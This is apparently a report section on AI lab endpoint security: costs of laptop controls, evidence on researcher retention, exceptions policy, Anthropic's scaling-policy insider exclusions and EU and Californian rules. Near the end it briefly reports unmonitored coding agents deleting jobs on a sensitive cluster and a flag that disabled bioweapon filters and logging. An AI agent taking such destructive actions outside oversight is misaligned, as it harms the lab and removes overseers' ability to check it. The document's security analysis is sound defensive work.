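If a lab has to pay researchers more to accept a control, that money is part of the control's cost. In the earlier worked example, raising the average pay of the lab's 500 researchers by $20,000 would increase the control's yearly cost from $3.25 million to $13.25 million. To pay for itself, the control would then have to cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion theft by about 1.3 percentage points, instead of 0.325.

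Trading firms also restrict what people do after they resign. G-Research put Allain on 12 months of garden leave, during which an employee receives pay but does no work and may not start the next job. The leave gives the firm's secrets a year to go out of date, including those the employee remembers, which laptop settings can't protect.

Such terms make it hard to judge from resignations whether researchers mind the security rules. Someone who dislikes the rules but doesn't want to spend a year away from research may stay, and someone who does leave may join another trading firm with similar rules. But a paid year off can be pleasant, so it may discourage fewer people from leaving than an unpaid ban would.

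Allain's lawyer told the court that the contract did not stop him from joining a competitor once his garden leave ended, according to an earlier judgment in the case, the High Court of Justice's *A & Anor v B* (2025). G-Research asked the judge to keep him away from competitors for three years from his resignation, and also wanted him to repay his bonus. His new employer had warned that it would withdraw its offer if he could not start on 6 April 2026, so he could have lost the job over even a short extension.

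Firms also fight over recruitment in court. Citadel recently won access to the communications of two executives at its rival Marshall Wace, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel wins access to Marshall Wace executives' communications in recruitment dispute*.

Garden leave would be expensive for an AI lab. If 25 of 500 researchers left each year and each received $500,000 while on leave, the lab would spend $12.5 million a year, nearly four times the cost of the lost time in the worked example. Many labs could not easily add a longer unpaid ban, because several are based in California, which enforces almost no agreement that stops a former employee from joining a competitor. A Californian lab that adopts a trading firm's computer rules will therefore have less legal power than the firm to stop researchers who dislike the rules from moving straight to a rival.

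## Checking the claim that strict controls drive talent away

No AI researcher appears to have publicly named laptop restrictions as a reason for leaving a lab, and no published figures separate the effect of security rules on retention from the effects of pay and morale. The talent argument could still be right, because losing a few people might do a lab more harm than a control prevents.

### The argument in four steps

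1. Few people can do the work. Only a relatively small group has the experience to train and improve the most advanced models, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Anthropic's filing to sell shares listed dependence on key staff as a risk, according to Human Resources Director's *Anthropic IPO filing flags talent and AI vendor risks for HR leaders* (2026).
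2. These people can move to a rival within days. In June 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic within a day of each other. Two of Jumper's colleagues soon followed him.
3. Rivals offer more freedom, so anyone who dislikes a new rule has somewhere better to go.
4. Each lab therefore fears to tighten its controls before the others do.

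Good evidence shows that researchers are scarce, but their mobility varies more than the argument assumes. A researcher in California can usually join a competitor immediately, but Fortune (2025) reports that some labs use strict non-compete agreements, which courts outside California may enforce. A work visa or unvested shares can also delay a move.

The claim that rivals offer more freedom has the least support. Labs don't publish their laptop settings, so a researcher has to rely on friends to learn what a rival allows. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all reportedly tightened their security, which leaves fewer labs with loose controls for a researcher to move to.

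The plainest statement of the fear of moving first comes from a commenter in an online discussion of lab security who, writing from experience of managing permissions, described employees "threatening to join your competitor if you add friction". This is one person's observation. The commenter didn't name a lab or show that anyone carried out the threat, and employees can threaten to leave much more easily than they can leave.

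### What AI researchers say they value

Surveys of AI researchers have asked about pay, colleagues and interesting work, but apparently not about control over their own computers. *Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) surveyed 254 people who had recently completed AI doctorates at leading US universities. Between 64% and 70% rated each of the following as extremely important in a job: opportunities for growth, colleagues and professional culture, interesting technical problems, and the ability to pursue their own research interests. About half said the same of salary and location.

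Access to computing power and data was among the least important factors in the survey. That result is probably out of date, since the survey ended in January 2020, before labs needed clusters as large as today's. Only 11% of the people contacted responded, and slightly more than half of the respondents worked at universities.

Security rules could still affect several things these researchers valued. A rule that keeps people from reading colleagues' work might harm the professional culture, and slow approvals might keep someone from trying an idea, but a 30-second prompt before installing a driver would hardly affect either.

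Respondents also found government jobs less attractive than jobs at universities or large companies in every respect except social impact. Government often has the strictest security, but respondents gave it low marks for pay, growth and research freedom, so security may not be why they prefer other employers.

In a more recent survey of a broader group, G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, polled 750 AI professionals in the United States in late 2024. About 70% called secure employment very important, 68% said the same of competitive pay and benefits, and 67% of work-life balance. Fewer than half were very satisfied with any of these. According to IT Brew (2025), most team leaders would consider switching jobs for a base salary between $100,000 and $249,000, so few of them can have been the researchers AI labs compete for hardest.

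Those researchers receive far larger offers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though he was not a neutral source on a rival's recruiting. By late 2026, Anthropic's personnel costs had passed $100,000 per employee per month, according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026). That is at least $1.2 million a year, somewhat more than the $1 million assumed for a researcher in the earlier example.

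For a researcher paid $1.2 million a year, a control that takes 0.65% of their time uses up $7,800 worth of it. A rival's offer could easily differ by a hundred times that amount. But when two offers are nearly equal, a small annoyance could determine which one the researcher accepts, and a researcher who feels distrusted may mind a rule far more than the lost time alone would explain.

### Publishing papers and configuring a laptop

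Scientists do give up money for some kinds of freedom. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern studied biologists with several job offers and compared the offers each one had received. Comparing pay between different people could hide any sacrifice, because employers that let their staff publish may also hire better scientists and pay them more. Stern found that the offers that allowed publishing came with lower pay.

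Stern's result applies only to publishing, though people who defend loose controls sometimes treat all research freedom as one thing. A scientist who accepts less pay in order to publish may be investing in a career, because a published paper carries its author's name and helps the author get the next job. Administrator rights don't help a career in this way, since they leave nothing to show a future employer.

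AI researchers have made the same argument about publishing. In 2016 Business Insider quoted a speaker from Facebook's AI research lab, which required its researchers to publish. The speaker said that a company can't hire scientists and forbid them to tell people what they are doing, "because you basically ruin their career".

The talent argument is strongest for dual appointments. A university post gives a researcher a way to publish, which makes it the closest of the five exceptions to the freedom that Stern studied. The argument is weaker for remote access to the cluster, which affects where a researcher can live, and weakest for administrator rights, unapproved software and personal devices.

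A lab could measure how much researchers value these freedoms by asking them to choose between pairs of imaginary jobs that differ only in pay and laptop rules. If most would accept an allowlist for an extra $2,000 a year, an allowlist is unlikely to drive many away. The lab should look at the range of answers as well as the average, because a few people may care intensely. It should also promise that the answers won't affect anyone's pay, or researchers will have a reason to exaggerate how much they dislike the controls.

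### Apple's secrecy and its first AI paper

The best-known case of a company relaxing its secrecy to recruit AI researchers is Apple in 2016. Richard Zemel, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Bloomberg in 2015 that Apple was "off the scale in terms of secrecy", according to Cult of Mac. Apple's researchers kept a low profile at the big AI conferences, while Google, Microsoft and Facebook showed off their work. 9to5Mac's *Apple AI researchers will be able to publish* mentions earlier claims that the best people in the field did not want to work for Apple because it would not let them publish.

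In December 2016 Russ Salakhutdinov, Apple's director of AI research, announced at a conference in Barcelona that the company would start publishing and engage more with academics. The aim was to attract and retain researchers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016). Apple's first AI paper appeared later that month but had been submitted on 15 November (Reisinger, *Apple Has Finally Published Its First AI Research Paper*, 2016), so the policy had evidently begun to change before the announcement.

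Apple's managers must have believed that secrecy was driving recruits away, since they changed a long-standing habit. But none of these reports gives hiring or retention figures from before and after the change. Apple's privacy policy was also an obstacle. Cult of Mac mentions that some AI students avoided the company because the policy kept it from collecting the customer data they wanted to work with.

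Apple's change concerned publishing papers and contact with academics. A company can allow both without giving researchers more control over their work laptops, so Apple's case supports generous publication rules but has little bearing on strict security controls for researchers' computers.

### Retention at labs that tightened

If strict controls drove many researchers away, labs that adopted them should have had trouble keeping and attracting people. The table shows retention rates and arrivals alongside the changes reported at each lab. The retention rates come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers. The arrivals come from Nolan's report of an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company that followed 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies.

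| Lab | Staff still there after two years | Arrivals for each departure | Reported tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | Allowlisting and limits on outgoing data, announced May 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | Tougher review of papers and a six-month embargo on some, reported April 2025 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | Narrower access to projects and blocked connections by default, reported July 2025 |
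| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | A superintelligence building closed to other staff, reported November 2026 |

The retention rates don't refute the talent argument, even though Anthropic has said the most about its endpoint controls and does best on both measures. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the rates cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023 and measure who remained two years later. That period ended before Anthropic announced its allowlist, so the rates can't show how its controls affected retention. Meta's mass layoffs in 2022 and 2023 may also account for part of its low rate.

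Zeki's more recent figures are evidence against a large effect. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, more than to any other company. They joined after Anthropic had announced allowlisting, and when it reportedly would not match Meta's highest pay offers. Either few of them minded the controls, or Anthropic's attractions mattered more to them. Anthropic was growing very fast and had not yet listed its shares, so new staff could hope for a large gain from their shares. The number of researchers it exempted from the controls is also unknown.

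OpenAI hired 5.7 people for each one who left in 2025, but a growing company can do that and still lose many staff. Its research and engineering workforce has grown by about 97% a year. With that ratio, a lab that grows from 100 people to 197 in a year must lose about 21. The same calculation for Anthropic, which has grown by 152% a year, gives about seven. Both results are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years, while the ratios are for 2025. OpenAI's departures could therefore have risen after it tightened its controls, even though it hired far more people than it lost.

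The effect of Meta's closed building is even harder to judge, because the date of the restriction isn't public and the rule mainly affects employees who work elsewhere. Meta attracted 21% of those who left DeepMind, but it also offered them a great deal of money.

DeepMind's decline is the only one in the table that anyone has linked to secrecy. The lab went from about 12 arrivals per departure in the second quarter of 2023 to about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Fortune that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think those rules may have made the lab less appealing. However, five current and former staff attributed the recent departures to rivals' cash offers, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, low morale and the chance to get shares in companies about to go public. Some had also joined to do open-ended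 research but ended up building products.

If secrecy did contribute to DeepMind's loss of staff, the case is consistent with Stern's study and Apple's reasoning, because DeepMind restricted publishing. None of the staff whose reasons for leaving Nolan describes mentioned laptops or access to systems.

### The reasons people give for leaving

Strict endpoint controls may drive researchers away even though no one has publicly resigned over them. Someone who leaves partly because of slow approvals will probably talk to the press about the new job instead. Candidates who turn down an offer because of the rules don't appear in retention figures. A lab can learn more by privately asking both groups for their reasons and whether security rules were among them.

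At least one prominent researcher has quit over a rule about where people work. Ian Goodfellow, who led a machine-learning team at Apple, left in 2022 and reportedly told colleagues that a more flexible return-to-office policy would have been better for the team. Apple's policy was not a security measure, but an AI lab would impose a similar burden if it allowed access to its cluster only from the office.

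Some staff have objected that security is too weak. AsiaOne and The Straits Times carried reports that OpenAI employees had warned the company's leaders about this. A lab that exempts its researchers to keep them happy may therefore annoy others who believe the work is dangerous or valuable enough to protect.

Researchers have influence over their employers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading a rebellion at their own companies. They can use that influence to demand stricter security as well as looser rules, so a manager should find out what they want before assuming they will resist strict controls.

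### Why each lab waits for the other

Fear of losing researchers can keep two labs on loose controls even if both would be better off with strict ones. Suppose strict controls cost a lab $5 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion theft by two percentage points, which is worth $20 million a year. If only one lab adopts them, ten of its researchers move to the other. Each researcher is worth $3 million a year to whichever lab employs them. (These numbers are invented.) The table gives each lab's yearly gain or loss in millions of dollars, compared with both labs keeping loose controls.

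| | Lab B stays loose | Lab B tightens |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A stays loose** | A: 0; B: 0 | A: +30; B: −15 |
| **Lab A tightens** | A: −15; B: +30 | A: +15; B: +15 |

If B keeps its controls loose, A loses $15 million by tightening its own. If B tightens, A gains $15 million by also tightening, but $30 million by staying loose and hiring B's researchers. A is therefore better off staying loose whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both stay loose and gain nothing, although each would gain $15 million if both tightened.

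The trap depends on how many people would move. Tightening controls saves a lab $15 million if nobody leaves, and each departure costs it $3 million, so five departures would cancel the savings. If only three people would leave, a lab that tightened alone would still gain $6 million and wouldn't need to wait for its rival.

In a lab with 500 researchers, five is 1%, which is too small a loss to see in an ordinary retention figure. At Anthropic's two-year retention rate, the lab would lose about 53 researchers in a typical year, and chance would often shift that number by about seven. A lab could lose five people to a control without noticing, or blame a control for five people who would have left anyway. Researchers also leave in groups, as Jumper's colleagues did, so one unhappy team leader could be enough to reach the limit.

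Anthropic's behaviour suggests that labs don't always wait for their rivals before tightening security. It announced allowlisting in 2025 though no rival had publicly committed to doing the same, so its managers presumably expected to lose few people or valued the protection highly. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads the company's filing to sell shares as saying that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, it will slow AI development only if the whole industry does. The two positions may differ because slowing development hurts a lab's business far more than an allowlist does.

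A common standard would remove the reason to wait, because a researcher who disliked the rules would find the same ones at the other lab. The two labs would move from the top left of the table to the bottom right. But if the standard were voluntary and nobody checked compliance, each lab could promise strict controls, quietly exempt its best researchers, and gain $30 million in this example. Outside assessors would need to count the exemptions as well as read the policy.

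A legal minimum would work by fining labs that keep loose controls. In the example, a lab gains $15 million by keeping its controls loose, whatever its rival does, so tightening them would be the better choice if the expected penalty exceeded $15 million. If inspectors caught half of all violations, the fine would have to exceed $30 million.

Either remedy works only for the labs it covers. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with three other senior researchers to start a company, Discovery Loop. If a rule covered only the largest developers, people like them would have another reason to leave. Extending it to every start-up would burden companies that have little worth stealing. A standard that applied once a company held valuable enough weights or research would avoid both problems, although new companies could still attract researchers by offering looser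 rules for a year or two.

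## Granting, limiting and ending an exception

Even a lab with sensible controls will sometimes have to exempt someone from them, because no list of approved tools covers every experiment. An exception for one task, on one machine, for a fixed time adds little risk. The danger comes from exceptions that remain after they are no longer needed or are extended to people who never needed them.

### Six steps

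These steps are a recommendation based on the practices described so far, not a published standard.

1. **Describe the task.** "I need root" names a permission. The request should explain what the researcher is trying to do and what went wrong without the permission.
2. **Find the narrowest permission that serves it.** Often the IT team can change one setting or preinstall one package, and then nobody needs an exception.
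3. **Add substitute protections.** If the exception lets unapproved programs run, for instance, the lab can cut that machine off from the code repository.
4. **Name an owner who accepts the risk.** This should be the person who answers for whatever a thief could reach, not the researcher who asks or the analyst who processes the form.
5. **Set an end date.** The permission should stop by itself on that day, and a renewal should need a new request.
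6. **Review what the researcher used.** If the log shows the same need again and again, the lab should change its standard set-up.

Anthropic's rules already require a stated reason and a second person's approval for access to model weights, and that access expires. In a non-binding plan from October 2024, Anthropic also said it would grant only the permissions necessary and give researchers easy-to-use tools that work without direct access to the weights. Good tools like these would prevent many requests for exceptions.

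### Root for three weeks

Suppose a researcher has written new GPU code that runs more slowly than expected, and asks for root for three weeks to profile it, which means measuring where the chip spends its time. (The details and figures are invented.)

The security team asks what the root access is for. The researcher wants to read the GPU's performance counters, hold the chip at a fixed clock speed so that timings are comparable, and try two newer drivers. An administrator can open the counters to ordinary users by changing one driver setting, but the other two tasks need root.

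| | Poor grant | Better grant |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | The researcher's everyday laptop | A separate GPU workstation |
| What it can reach | The main code repository, chat, e-mail and the cluster | A copy of the code under test and an internal package server |
| Permission | Administrator rights for everything | Root on that workstation only |
| Record | A log on the laptop, which root can erase | A log that the workstation sends to another server as each command runs |
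| Owner | Nobody, or "IT" | The director responsible for the training code |
| End | None | Day 21, automatically |
| Afterwards | Nothing | The IT team wipes the workstation and reads the log with the researcher |

The poor grant might not even work, since a recent MacBook has no Nvidia chip to profile.

The workstation doesn't need the real weights either. The speed of most GPU code depends mainly on the size of the matrices rather than the numbers in them, so the researcher can fill them with random values. This works less well for models that send different inputs to different parts of the network, because in these models the values determine how much work each part does. For those, the researcher could record how the real model distributes its inputs and reproduce that pattern with random data.

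The GPU code may itself be a valuable secret, and an attacker who took over the workstation could copy it. Under the better exception, the attacker could steal only that code.

At the prices assumed earlier, the better grant costs about $2,600 more than the poor one. That covers four hours of an IT engineer's time, two hours for the researcher to move the code, and five minutes a day of switching between machines. It excludes the GPU, which the work needs in either case. If a theft would cost $1 billion, the extra expense is justified if it lowers the chance of theft by about 1 in 380,000. Setting an end date costs almost nothing, and three weeks of root access exposes a machine for only 2% as long as three years.

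Suppose the log shows that the researcher used root 170 times to read counters, 28 times to set the clock speed and twice to install a driver. The next person with the same task would not need full root access if the lab let users read the counters on its profiling workstations without root, allowed `sudo` only for the clock command, and had the IT team install drivers on request.

### Preparing before a restriction applies

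A lab will get fewer requests for exceptions if it finds out what a new rule would break before enforcing it. Yonatan Cale, who has written short public advice for AI labs' security chiefs, suggests three kinds of early work for a lab that may one day move its research onto an air-gapped network (one with no internet connection).

Cale's first suggestion is to find out which websites staff depend on, with their consent, and look for substitutes one site at a time. For example, the lab could download a copy of Wikipedia, or buy some employees a separate computer for social media and see whether they like it. The second is to test secure ways of working while the old ones remain available. If researchers complain that a new way of accessing the weights is too slow, they can go back to the old one while the security team improves the design. The third is to do slow groundwork that inconveniences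 nobody, such as laying extra network cables and leaving them unused. Cale assumes that a security team is short of attention but has money, so it can delegate much of this work.

These are toy examples, and Cale offers no measurements. The best support comes from similar work at Anthropic, although nothing shows that Cale inspired it. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its public safety roadmap that it had built prototype high-security environments and run real workloads in them to find out how much they would reduce productivity. It had also examined which systems would take longest to change before it could work on an air-gapped network. Figma's use of monitor mode before lockdown supports the more modest idea of counting the problems a restriction would cause before enforcing it.

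Anthropic has not published the productivity loss it measured, and it put most of its effort into the prototypes rather than into matching physical security. In May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, and it postponed this phase of the project from May to September to work on more ordinary security improvements. Nobody appears to have tested whether substitutes for websites satisfy researchers for months at a time. A trial that people can leave may attract those who mind the restrictions least, as Google's 2023 pilot may have done. A lab running such a trial should therefore ask some of its heaviest users of outside tools to take part, and record why anyone returns to their old setup.

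### Exceptions inside the standard itself

A lab can also write its security standard to exclude some people, who then don't need an exception. The clearest public example is Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, which the company applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass harm.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) listed the groups that ASL-3 must protect model weights against, including criminal hackers, corporate spies and the company's own employees. A footnote excluded "sophisticated" insiders, a term that covers anyone, regardless of skill, who has continuing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Earlier versions had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

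The standard therefore doesn't cover theft by the researchers whose laptops matter most, but it still covers theft by a criminal group that takes over one of those laptops. So the footnote gives the company no reason to relax the controls on them.

Anthropic explained its reasons in the policy's changelog. For weapons, it worried most about many people using an unguarded model, which it thought was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than from theft. It judged that the few employees able to steal a model did not change that risk much. For automated AI research, it worried about sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't require theft.

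In an online discussion, a critic argued that the definition could also cover people at Anthropic's partners, such as companies whose machines process the weights. The critic thought this might mean hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, some with interests opposed to Anthropic's. An Anthropic employee replied that the standard does protect against partners' staff who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights. The employee added that a theft by someone outside the standard's scope would still be a security incident. The critic accepted that the exclusion might be reasonable but didn't accept that the policy made it clear. The critic has a good case about the lack of clarity, since the footnote refers to access to *systems* that process weights and doesn't mention authorisation.

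The timing also invites suspicion, because the change took effect on 14 May 2025, the month Anthropic first released a model under ASL-3. The company may have noticed a badly drafted rule while checking its compliance, or may have loosened a rule it could not meet. The public documents fit either explanation. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects AI labs to rewrite a risk threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and wants it to be much harder to change rules just before they apply.

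The newest version found, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July 2026 and no longer specifies which insiders ASL-3 covers. The exclusion now appears in the company's February and August 2026 risk reports instead. Version 3.4 recommends that developers guard against malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive, once AI can automate research. But this advice is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. Anthropic introduced this approach in February 2026, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company justified it mainly as a response to a collective action problem, much like the one that keeps rival labs from tightening their controls.

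Other parts of the same policies are better models for an exception. Version 2.2 let the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy approve interim measures if these gave the same assurance as the standard, and required them to tell the board. Anthropic's example was keeping the weights on a single-purpose isolated network until the full controls were ready. Version 2.2 also required the company to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must either keep to the protections described in its risk reports or report noteworthy deviations, including temporary ones. A lab could combine these rules and apply them to changes of scope too. Anyone who narrowed the standard would then have to name a substitute protection and a date for reconsidering the change.

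### What the EU and California ask for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers endpoints only lightly. Developers can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models should state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders.

Under an appendix to the chapter, developers should install tools that detect intrusions on all their networks and devices, update software regularly and set rules for removable media. They should keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, receive an alert if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, and review at least every six months who and what can access the weights. The appendix does not ban local administrator rights, require allowlisting on every laptop or mention university posts, and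 it protects weights much more directly than research ideas.

Under the code, a developer may depart from a listed measure only if it achieves the same objective in another way. The code doesn't require the exception to have an end date or a named owner.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers, those with over $500 million in yearly revenue, to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by internal or external parties. The law does not mention endpoints or set a minimum level of security, so a developer could arguably comply by describing modest protections accurately.

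SB 53 could still affect laptop exceptions indirectly, because it forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer could be penalized if its framework promised that only approved software runs on staff computers while hundreds of researchers were exempt, though this is an inference from the law's wording rather than a decided case. Anthropic covers the protection of weights in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, so the scope of ASL-3 doesn't determine what the company has promised under Californian law.

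### What outside assessors can see

Outside assessors can see more than the public, but no published review appears to cover exceptions on researchers' laptops. In May 2025 Anthropic acknowledged exceptions to its security controls, but in its February 2026 report it said simply that "only pre-approved software can execute on employee devices". The caveats in the August report are redacted, so the public can't tell whether the exceptions have ended.

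Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to arrange an external review of its risk report only if its models can automate AI research and the public report leaves out important information. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also demand a review but had not done so for the August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). At least one reviewer sees each section of the report, apart from anything Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights, but Anthropic may divide the sections among several reviewers. A separate review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether they worked.

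METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* gives an idea of the access that assessors get. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw a private document with supporting evidence and five passages missing from the public version of the February report. But its review was about automated research, not computer security. Anthropic has since committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, and plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on what access such evaluators need.

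An assessor judging a lab's exceptions should ask for the full register, with job titles in place of names if necessary. The register should show how old each exception is, what the exempt machine can reach and how many requests the lab refused. The assessor should then inspect a random sample of laptops, because the register won't include exceptions that nobody recorded.

### Signs of failure

An exemption from Anthropic's AI safeguards recently spread beyond the people it was meant for. A software flag intended only for internal use switched off the filters that stop the company's models from helping with biological weapons. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the flag also applied to about 50,000 contractors vetted by outside vendors. It also switched off the logging of suspicious requests, so reviewers never saw them. Anthropic later searched the saved conversations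 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The flag exempted people from AI filters rather than computer security controls, but a forgotten laptop exemption could fail in the same way, especially if it also turned off the software that would report it.

| Sign | How to check | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions never expire | Count those past their end date or without one | Switch them off in small batches and see who objects |
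| Whole teams are exempt | Compare the number of people exempt with the number who used the permission last month | Keep it for the users and remove it for the rest |
| Executives are exempt | List senior staff's devices separately | Apply the same rules, and give their assistants better tools if convenience was the reason |
| Nobody refuses a request | Count how many requests reviewers refused or narrowed | Send reviewers a few deliberately excessive test requests |
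| The exempt machine sends no logs | Compare the register with the machines that reported this week | Suspend the exception until the logs return |

Exceptions without end dates accumulate. A lab that grants ten a month will have 240 after two years, and some will belong to people who have changed jobs. If each exception expired after three weeks, about seven would be in force at any time.

Reviewers who never refuse a request may still be careful, since researchers may ask only for what they need. The share of requests that reviewers narrow is more informative. If the reviewer in the GPU example had approved root on the everyday laptop, the register would have recorded another approval, and only the lack of changes to the request would have shown that nobody had asked what the root access was for.

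Some exemptions are justified but still leave a security gap. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed that a fairly small minority of employees had opted out of automated monitoring of their coding agents, some because they worked with user data that the monitor could not yet protect adequately. According to rud.is, the agents described earlier that deleted jobs on a sensitive Anthropic cluster were also unmonitored, though it is unclear whether the employee using them had opted out for the same reason. A lab that grants an exemption for this reason should keep unmonitored agents away from its most sensitive clusters until the monitor can protect the data adequately.
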